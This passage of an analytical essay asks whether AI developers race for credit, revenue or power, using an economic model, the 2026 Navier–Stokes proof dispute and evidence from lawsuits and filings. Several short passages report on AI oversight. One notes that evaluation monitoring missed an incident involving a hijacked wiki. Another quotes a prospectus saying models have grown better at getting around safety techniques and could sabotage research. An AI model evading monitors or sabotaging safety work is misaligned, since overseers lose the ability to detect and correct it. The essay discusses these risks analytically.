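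If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source, the labs would slow to the common-rule pace without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a lab could not bring its own arrival forward by a month without doing the same for the other two. It would therefore face three times as much added danger for each month it gained.

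In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Instant publication removes the commercial lead, but labs could still race for credit by trying to publish each finding first, and the model includes no reward for that.

### A figure fitted to an assumed speed

Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set the contest sensitivity, *κ*, to 0.075 because that value produces this split in the model. Nobody measured it. At the resulting speed, another month of delay would remove 8.25 per cent of the hazard. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain why labs turn down a month of delay that removes up to 0.75 per cent. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 percentage points to a contest for commercial leadership.

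Any other reward for arriving sooner would produce the same remainder, so the calculation cannot show whether the labs want credit, national power, or to stop a less careful company from winning. Gan acknowledges that fitting the model to a speed cannot even separate the size of the prize from the contest sensitivity. Halving the prize's share of the stakes and doubling the sensitivity would give an equally good fit.

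The remainder also depends on how dangerous the labs think AI is. If they think full-speed development has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 75, they expect a month's delay at the racing pace to remove only 1.7 per cent of the hazard. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second, for an average of 44. If the labs put the chance of catastrophe below about 12 per cent, they would race at least as fast as Gan assumed even if speed did not help them win a prize.

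Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and with that assumption they should be higher. Still, if a company's leaders believed something close to the survey figures, they might be hurrying because they are impatient and expect others to suffer most of the damage, not because they are racing.

The model also leaves out everyone except the labs. Its hazard externality of 0.5 per cent covers the harm one lab does to the other two, and its common rule is the one best for the three of them. The public would probably want less danger than that, though it might also want the benefits of AI sooner. The contest could still be important if the public were included, since removing it first takes away 63 of the 75 points even when the comparison is with no risk at all.

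The model's results also depend on the assumption that each lab picks one pace at the start and keeps to it, so it cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. Another assumption is that labs earn nothing from sales to customers during takeoff. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* produces the assumed pace, and with *κ* kept at 0.075, the labs race as fast as the model allows.

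### Where credit could enter

Gan's prize is commercial, but part of it could plausibly be credit. Suppose credit makes up a fifth of the prize and then disappears, while *κ* and *B* stay the same. The prize falls from 3*B* to 2.4*B*, and its share of the stakes falls from 50 to 44 per cent. The contest part of the hurdle falls from 7.5 to 6.7 per cent, and the whole hurdle from about 8.3 to 7.4 per cent.

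Judging from Gan's results for nearby values, the labs would then spend about a third of their computing power on capability research rather than half. Takeoff would last two to three months longer, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to roughly 70 per cent. These gains would be well worth having, but the labs would still be racing.

This illustration assumes that credit is no more sensitive to timing than market leadership. But in the model a month's head start barely changes who wins the commercial prize, while under the priority rule it can decide who gets most of the credit. Suppose instead that credit is a separate prize worth only 2 per cent of everything at stake, but that a month's head start doubles a lab's odds of winning it. The contest sensitivity of credit is then 0.69, and credit adds 2 × 0.69 × 0.02, or about 2.8 percentage points, to the hurdle. As in Polborn's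 model, a small prize can have a large effect if a narrow lead decides who gets it.

Sharing credit would weaken that effect by narrowing the gap between first and second place. If AI labs divided credit about as evenly as the teams in Hill and Stein's protein races did, the effect would shrink from 2.8 points to about a third of a point. If the labs overestimated the winner's share as much as the biologists did, the effect would be about 1.2 points.

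Even these figures apply only if a lab has to develop its most capable system faster to win the credit. A company that can prove a famous theorem with a system it has already built may hurry the proof and the announcement without developing its next system any faster. The models also treat each lab as a single decision-maker, but the researchers who would get the credit may not be the people who decide how long to spend on safety tests.

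## What happened when AI companies competed for credit in mathematics?

A contest for credit can affect safety if winning requires a developer to rush its systems and not just its announcements. The Navier–Stokes dispute of 2026 is a useful test because both sides publicly described what they did and when, and because OpenAI's proof came from a model it was still training.

### From a rumour to a proof

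The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, and the simpler Euler equations describe fluids without it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in finite time. The official prize problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. By 2023, they had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up for a version of the Euler equations. But the force in their solution was too rough to meet the prize's requirements.

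Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster says they succeeded for the Euler equations on 15 August, with a great deal of help from AI models, including OpenAI's. A week later they verified the proof with Lean, software that checks every logical step. Then they began rewriting the proof so that people could read it.

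On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. The rumour and the model's unusually strong performance prompted the company to try the model on every open prize problem and a few others.

OpenAI ran the model as thousands of agents, which worked in groups and messaged each other. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that solutions can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of roughly 10,000 found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

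Buckmaster had heard a version of the rumour too. He says he emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that he and Alpöge were working together privately, not for Anthropic, and would publish soon. The mathematician asked for details so that OpenAI could avoid competing with them, and offered computing power. Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. By his account, neither side told the other what it was trying to prove.

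Contrary to the rumour, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, let alone two prize problems, but OpenAI learned this only on 6 September, when it already had a finished proof. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists greatly overestimate the risk of being scooped. OpenAI similarly overestimated its rivals' progress, and it had thousands of agents it could use to compete with them.

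Buckmaster spoke twice that day with OpenAI researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck, and the talks went badly. He and Alpöge released three results just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later.

### What the two sides dispute

Neither side disputes that a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force, but claims priority for Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not solved. The two sides disagree mostly about private conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process has tested either account.

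| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was this an Anthropic project? | No, it was a personal collaboration | Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models, and Alpöge's posts suggested that Anthropic was involved |
| Did Bubeck try to take credit from Alpöge? | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship | Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work |
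| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster? | Yes, by asking why he would ruin his career | Bubeck says he was responding to slander, and that he withdrew the remark at once. He has apologised for it |
| Did people steer the model? | Yes, a whole team did, although Bubeck had written of "very little human input" | Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics |
| Did OpenAI use the pair's work? | He does not know | OpenAI says it saw none of the work before its release, but cannot rule out an indirect benefit from their data |

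In the dispute over authorship, Buckmaster says that OpenAI invited him alone to write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck describes a similar offer, for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewrite, and admits saying that it "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". In both accounts, OpenAI was reluctant to make a rival's employee an author of the paper about its own result. The accounts leave open whether Bubeck was ever also referring to Buckmaster and Levent's own papers.

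That reluctance suggests OpenAI cared which company got the credit, since Alpöge had much the same claim as a mathematician as Buckmaster did. But Bubeck also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from the Euler equations to the Navier–Stokes equations, and says he did not know how to handle giving an Anthropic employee access. That worry is about trade secrets and would have arisen even if nobody cared about credit.

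OpenAI's published account partly supports Buckmaster's position on human input. Staff chose which problems to pursue, gave the agents the Euler result as a starting point, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. Bubeck may have meant that nobody supplied any mathematics.

The question about data is harder to settle. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of hardly anyone else taking that approach. Scientific American reported that, according to Bubeck, OpenAI solved the Euler problem by a totally different method, but its method for the Navier–Stokes proof was similar to the pair's.

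The similarity could have an innocent explanation. The official statement of the problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it assigned groups of agents to every version. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on that work.

OpenAI says that nobody looked up the pair's data, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Mills reported that the company doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. TNW concludes that the matter depends on which accounts the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether it will release the agents' logs.

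### Was credit the motive?

The prize money doesn't explain OpenAI's effort. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The prize is $1 million, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it. The theorem has no immediate practical use either, because the equations treat fluids as continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave curiosity as the reason, writing that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a prize problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too". An AI company has good reason to want to know quickly if a rival's model can do something its own can't, whether or not the public ever hears about it.

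But a company can satisfy its curiosity without publishing. OpenAI published the proof three days after finding it, and explained that it wanted people to know how fast AI is improving and what its next models might be able to do. That explanation may be sincere, but it would also fit an advertisement for a model that customers can't use yet.

OpenAI's offers to share the credit count against the idea that it simply wanted to be first. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge promised the pair "all the academic accolades", and the company proposed a joint release. Altman says that OpenAI also offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster describes similar offers, which he turned down. Joint releases might also help reduce racing more generally.

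The offers were less generous than they sound. When Bubeck promised the pair the accolades, he thought they had already earned them by solving Navier–Stokes. Under all the later offers that either side describes, the world would still have learned that OpenAI's model had produced the proof. OpenAI seems to have been willing to give up the scholarly credit, which goes to people, while keeping the prestige of having built the model. Its paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, lists "OpenAI" as the sole author.

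OpenAI would probably still have tested the model on hard mathematics if nobody could have found out whose model had solved the problem. It is less likely that the company would have spent millions of dollars on prize problems that week. The desire for recognition therefore probably made OpenAI move faster, though much of its value may have been commercial.

Buckmaster and Alpöge are a clearer example of racing. They had decided not to rush out a computer-checked proof with an unpolished paper, and Buckmaster says they would rather have spent weeks on the writing. But they published the day after learning that OpenAI had a bigger result. Buckmaster also wanted people to hear his version of events, so priority may not have been his only reason, but his decision had little to do with selling anything.

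### What the hurry cost

Buckmaster and Alpöge's haste made their papers worse. Buckmaster wrote that one paper "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised for it. Lean had already verified the proofs, so the haste did not affect their correctness, but the papers explained poorly why the proofs work. Like the structural biologists who feared a rival, the pair stopped improving their work early, and someone can fix the resulting flaws later.

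We know much less about how OpenAI's haste affected safety. The company started the effort four days after it began training the model, and later switched the agents to a version with more training. It says it kept the same strict safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, that it uses in all evaluations of its frontier models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model ran on computers with heightened security and had no live access to the web.

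Brown also disclosed that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. No monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. This suggests that the safeguards had improved by September, but it is also a reason not to treat a general assurance about monitoring as proof that it works.

Neither OpenAI nor Buckmaster has described any harm from the effort. But OpenAI has not said which tests for dangerous behaviour the model had passed before thousands of agents began using it, or whether staff skipped or shortened any tests to start sooner. The agents sent 4.9 million messages, far more than people could read in a week, so the monitoring must have depended largely on software. Outsiders cannot tell how reliably that software would have detected misbehaviour by the agents.

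There is no sign that OpenAI trained the model faster to win. It had begun the training before it heard the rumour, and the contest changed what it did with the model in the first week. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in total, with computing power that OpenAI could have used to develop its next system. By diverting computing power, a race to prove theorems might slow the more dangerous race to develop new systems, unless the acclaim brings in enough money to buy more computing power than the proofs use.

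In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". It had launched the effort a week earlier in response to a rumour.

### The medallists' declaration and its critics

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, objects to rushed papers and also warns that mass-producing proofs could destroy the culture in which people reach "conceptual understanding and insight". It holds that solving problems is mainly a means to that understanding. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the signatories see mathematics as a test case for other professions and for society as a whole.

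One of the medallists, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. He now wrote that companies were "increasingly focused on the race" to build extremely powerful AI, regardless of its value to society. His change of mind carries some weight because he had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. But the medallists are experts on how the race affects mathematics, and they are in no better position than other outsiders to judge how carefully companies test their models.

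Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he argues that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, which includes him, that something was wrong with their temperament. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and gets early and free access to some of its models, but said the company has never paid him.

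*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further replies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, pointed out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He thought it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. He was unsurprised that companies have commercial aims, and regretted that the medallists had missed a chance to press for better rewards within mathematics.

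Doğan's argument is relevant to the origins of racing because mathematicians decided which problems were famous, and attached prizes to some of them, long before AI companies took an interest. The companies joined an existing contest for credit, and mathematicians could change some of its rules without the companies' consent.

The other reply came from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, which competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. He predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, so machine-checked proofs would simply add to their tools. He also wrote that AI "disrupts the traditional value system that awards prizes and prestige" to whoever first solves a difficult problem.

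If Nguyen is right, races for mathematical credit may eventually end on their own. People admire the solution of a famous problem because they think it required exceptional ingenuity, and they may admire it less once it seems to require only enough computing power. The companies could then compete over something else. In the autumn of 2026, they were still competing hard for credit in mathematics.

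### More announcements, closer together

AI companies were already publicising mathematical results before the quarrel. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but had found a related result while trying. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the result. Quanta Magazine describes the competition that summer as "if not friendly, at least not openly acrimonious".

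Later in September, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* gave rivals another reason to hurry. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain logical puzzles.

Those results were checked less thoroughly than it first appeared. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that it proves the right statement. Anthropic's paper says that AI models did this check for its own proof.

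A similar gap appeared in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory. OpenAI had taken the result to a committee chaired by the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to support its claim. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

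Some people criticised the committee for holding back the proof while checking it. The committee still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should set the policy. It released all the remaining material on 25 November.

OpenAI let others control the release, which shows that it does not always rush to publish. But people already knew that it had the result, so it lost little credit by waiting. Waiting before telling anybody would have been a bigger sacrifice. The missing credit also suggests that hurried publication isn't the only reason AI companies neglect earlier work. The committee had weeks to look at this proof before releasing it, and OpenAI could have used that time to improve the citations.

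Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to Navier–Stokes on 20 November with a stronger result than OpenAI's. Its reception might have shown how much credit a better but later proof can earn. But according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge announced the same day that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which overshadowed the Navier–Stokes result.

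The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called this version an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A few more weeks of work would have improved Buckmaster's Euler paper but would hardly have fixed this one, so its unreadability is poor evidence of haste. Alpöge did have reason to expect competition, since OpenAI had tried every open prize problem in September, but it is unknown whether that made him publish sooner.

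MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper credited only the company. A researcher at a company that publishes in its own name has less personal reason to hurry, although colleagues and future employers will probably know who did the work.

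Three days later, both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proofs establish that some polynomials in the class VNP cannot be computed efficiently using only arithmetic. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic posted first and OpenAI followed about four hours later. The proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026), a Czech report, describes them as independent.

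OpenAI had needed 17 hours just to formalise and check its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, so it probably had most or all of its VP ≠ VNP proof ready when Anthropic posted. Anthropic's announcement may have prompted OpenAI to publish sooner, but it can hardly have sped up the discovery. One company may have been holding back a finished result, or both may have heard rumours. The timing could also be a coincidence of the kind Merton thought normal in science, made more likely by the two companies trying similar models on the same famous problems.

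Coming second by four hours seems to have hurt OpenAI very little, since both news reports named the two companies in their headlines. In a contest like this, a company risks more by having no proof than by publishing a few hours late. It can protect itself by keeping agents at work on famous problems and stockpiling finished proofs, neither of which requires it to cut safety tests. But it also needs a model about as capable as its rival's, which gives it a reason to develop the next model faster.

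## Are frontier developers racing for credit or for something else?

OpenAI spent several million dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, but frontier developers spend far more on building models to sell. Their leaders also cite safety and national security as reasons to be first. The table lists five possible motives and how each would tend to affect a company's behaviour.

| Motive | Publishing | Release dates | Secrecy |
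|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and prestige | Announces impressive results early, under its own name | Tries to announce before rivals, even if the product comes later | Hides results only until they are ready |
| Revenue and investment | Publishes what advertises its products | Releases products before customers or investors choose a rival | Protects methods that rivals could copy |
| Strategic power | Publishes little | May keep its best systems for itself | Hides what its systems can do |
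| Belief that it is the safest developer | Shares safety methods, even with rivals | Slows down once it has a comfortable lead | Hides dangerous capabilities |
| National rivalry | Shares more with its own government than with the public | Hurries when a foreign competitor gets close | Guards mainly against foreign competitors |

All five motives give a company a reason to want the most capable model, and a company may have several at once. Its behaviour reveals the most about its motives when they conflict. For instance, a company that wants to lead only for safety's sake should slow down once it is far ahead, while one that wants revenue might not. Such cases are rare, so most of the evidence comes from what company leaders have written or said in testimony.

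### What OpenAI's founders feared

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial in 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The dispute made many of the founders' private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

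Altman raised the idea of a new AI project with Musk in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk gave a similar account in court, testifying that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

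Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world. He told his colleagues to build "a high sense of urgency" into the company.

The founders soon distrusted each other too. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create "an AGI dictatorship". They added that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI.

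Fear that a rival will misuse AGI can keep a race going even if nobody cares about credit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might get there first and misuse it. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam objected to the rushed timeline.

The emails are better evidence than the companies' public statements because their writers didn't expect strangers to read them. But Altman and Brockman were trying to persuade a donor who was afraid of Google, so they had reason to emphasise Google. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses which documents to bring up. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer suggested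 in court that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge.

### Money and China

Altman first proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, to keep money from influencing the research. Their financial gains would then be "uncorrelated to what they build".

That changed once the founders realised how much computing power they would need. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that building AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On this account, OpenAI wanted revenue and investment so that it could compete, but had other reasons for competing.

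The founders also stood to become very rich. In their September 2017 letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions, and said this was why they hadn't challenged Musk's demand for control. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a journal entry from the same year in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Sherwood News quotes a longer passage from the journal, in which he was also looking for a way "to get out from Elon", so money was not his only concern.

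China came up less often. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's AI plans and called them perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at some later date. But the founders had already been worrying about Google for two years, so China cannot explain why they started.

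### What OpenAI wanted credit for

OpenAI's founders discussed credit mostly as a way to get other things. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of its launch announcement was to attract top talent. A few weeks later Sutskever argued that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes".

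In February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". It had to make talented people "sit up and take notice", though it did not have to be a major breakthrough. Sutskever answered that they could achieve something conventionally significant in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be harder and riskier and would take longer. A deadline for impressing recruits can therefore affect what researchers work on as well as how fast they work.

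OpenAI got its showpiece in August 2017, when its software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Brockman and Musk had planned to announce the win around the game's biggest tournament. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the victory "the triggering event". The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

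It is hard to tell how much the publicity mattered. Musk received regular progress reports, and three weeks earlier Sutskever had told him the software was on track to beat every human within a month. The victory may have moved him because it proved the technology worked, which he would have learned even if OpenAI had kept the result secret. In early 2018, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people in fundraising conversations that AGI might arrive within ten years. A private demonstration can show investors that the technology works, even if the public doesn't know who was first.

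OpenAI cared less about academic credit. On 31 January 2018 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told the other leaders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to compare laboratories by their major demonstrations of working systems, and counted only two in the previous five years, one by DeepMind and one by OpenAI.

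In the same email, Brockman complained that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a cooperative body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". So Brockman did care about prestige, but he wanted OpenAI to earn it through spectacular demonstrations rather than papers. Those demonstrations needed ever more computing power, so pursuing this kind of credit is more likely to speed up AI development than pursuing credit for papers.

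Developers can also gain prestige by being careful. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and thought that keeping it would require more work on safety. He wrote that the company was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Under the charter that Altman sent Musk that April, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. A company that mainly wanted credit would be unlikely to define success that way. But the promise was easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI had no leading product to give up.

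### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, deserves more weight than a press release because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

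Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to go faster. The commercial pressure must come from elsewhere, such as the cost of computing power or the fear of losing customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

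In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about the dangers of relying on AI in this way. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude already writes much of its code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misbehaving model could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their trustworthiness "may decline as a result".

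Anthropic thus expects to lose commercially unless it does something it considers dangerous. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition for customers encourages risk-taking, and it has little to do with credit. This expectation also fits the belief that Anthropic is a safer winner than its rivals, because a company that went out of business would have no influence over how others build AI.

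Anthropic has also turned down business. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company interested only in revenue or in serving its government would probably have agreed to the military's terms. Anthropic may have expected the refusal to win respect from its staff and other customers, but it warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the resulting court case ends.

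### Warnings from staff

Several employees have blamed competition for making AI companies less careful. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, The State of AI reported. That month, the company's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as people intend, wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

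*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people thought the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

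OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If that delay was substantial, it is evidence that a company can slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals.

The employees named profit as the danger, which is evidence against credit being the main cause of racing. But most of them were anonymous, and they were predicting what executives would do. They could also notice pressure more easily than they could learn the reason for it. A safety tester told to finish before a rival would feel much the same pressure whether the reason was a sales target or an executive's pride.

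### Did competition cut safety checks?

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on preparing for AGI and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team. She testified in the Musk case that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

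The pursuit of sales explains this case better than the pursuit of credit. Releasing a model in one country through another company's search engine is a poor way to win recognition for it, but a good way to improve or test a product. The failure also shows that a developer's own safety process may not bind its business partners. Campbell's testimony does not establish that Microsoft hurried because of a rival, or that anyone was harmed.

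Campbell also testified that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation, where people often discussed safety, into one focused on products. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that, under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI had probably needed a lot of funding. OpenAI closed another safety group, the Superalignment team, at around the same time. The closures are weaker evidence than the missed evaluation, because closing a team might mean less care or just a reorganisation. Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness, so they presumably expected her evidence to help him.

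The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is harder to classify, because OpenAI could have wanted to release a chatbot early for credit, for sales, or out of curiosity about how people would use it. Shivon Zilis, who was on OpenAI's board, testified that it "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without properly telling the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* adds that Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint was about communication. A board that isn't told about a release can't ask whether the company has tested the product enough, but the tests may still have been adequate.

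AI companies have also raced to sell shares. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed its first paperwork for a listing, ahead of OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought being first could be decisive, because investors might not want two huge AI listings at once. That gives the first company to list a reward much like the one scientists get under the priority rule, but in money. A company preparing to list has an extra reason to keep releasing products on time. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models.

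### What researchers want

A company can be racing for revenue while the people who work there care more about recognition. OpenAI's early pay negotiations give some idea of what researchers would sacrifice. In February 2016 Brockman was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take in shares. He listed what some researchers could earn elsewhere:

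- Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year, much of it in shares.
- Google was paying another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares.
- Facebook had verbally offered a member of OpenAI's founding team about $1.25 million a year.

Some people accepted much less than they could have earned. Zilis later noted the view that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions to OpenAI by leaving Google. People who took less may have wanted recognition, but they may equally have believed in the mission, liked their colleagues or expected to get rich later. Their sacrifice was also smaller than the salaries suggest, because Brockman valued the shares that replaced the first year's bonus at about $750,000 by the time recruits could sell them.

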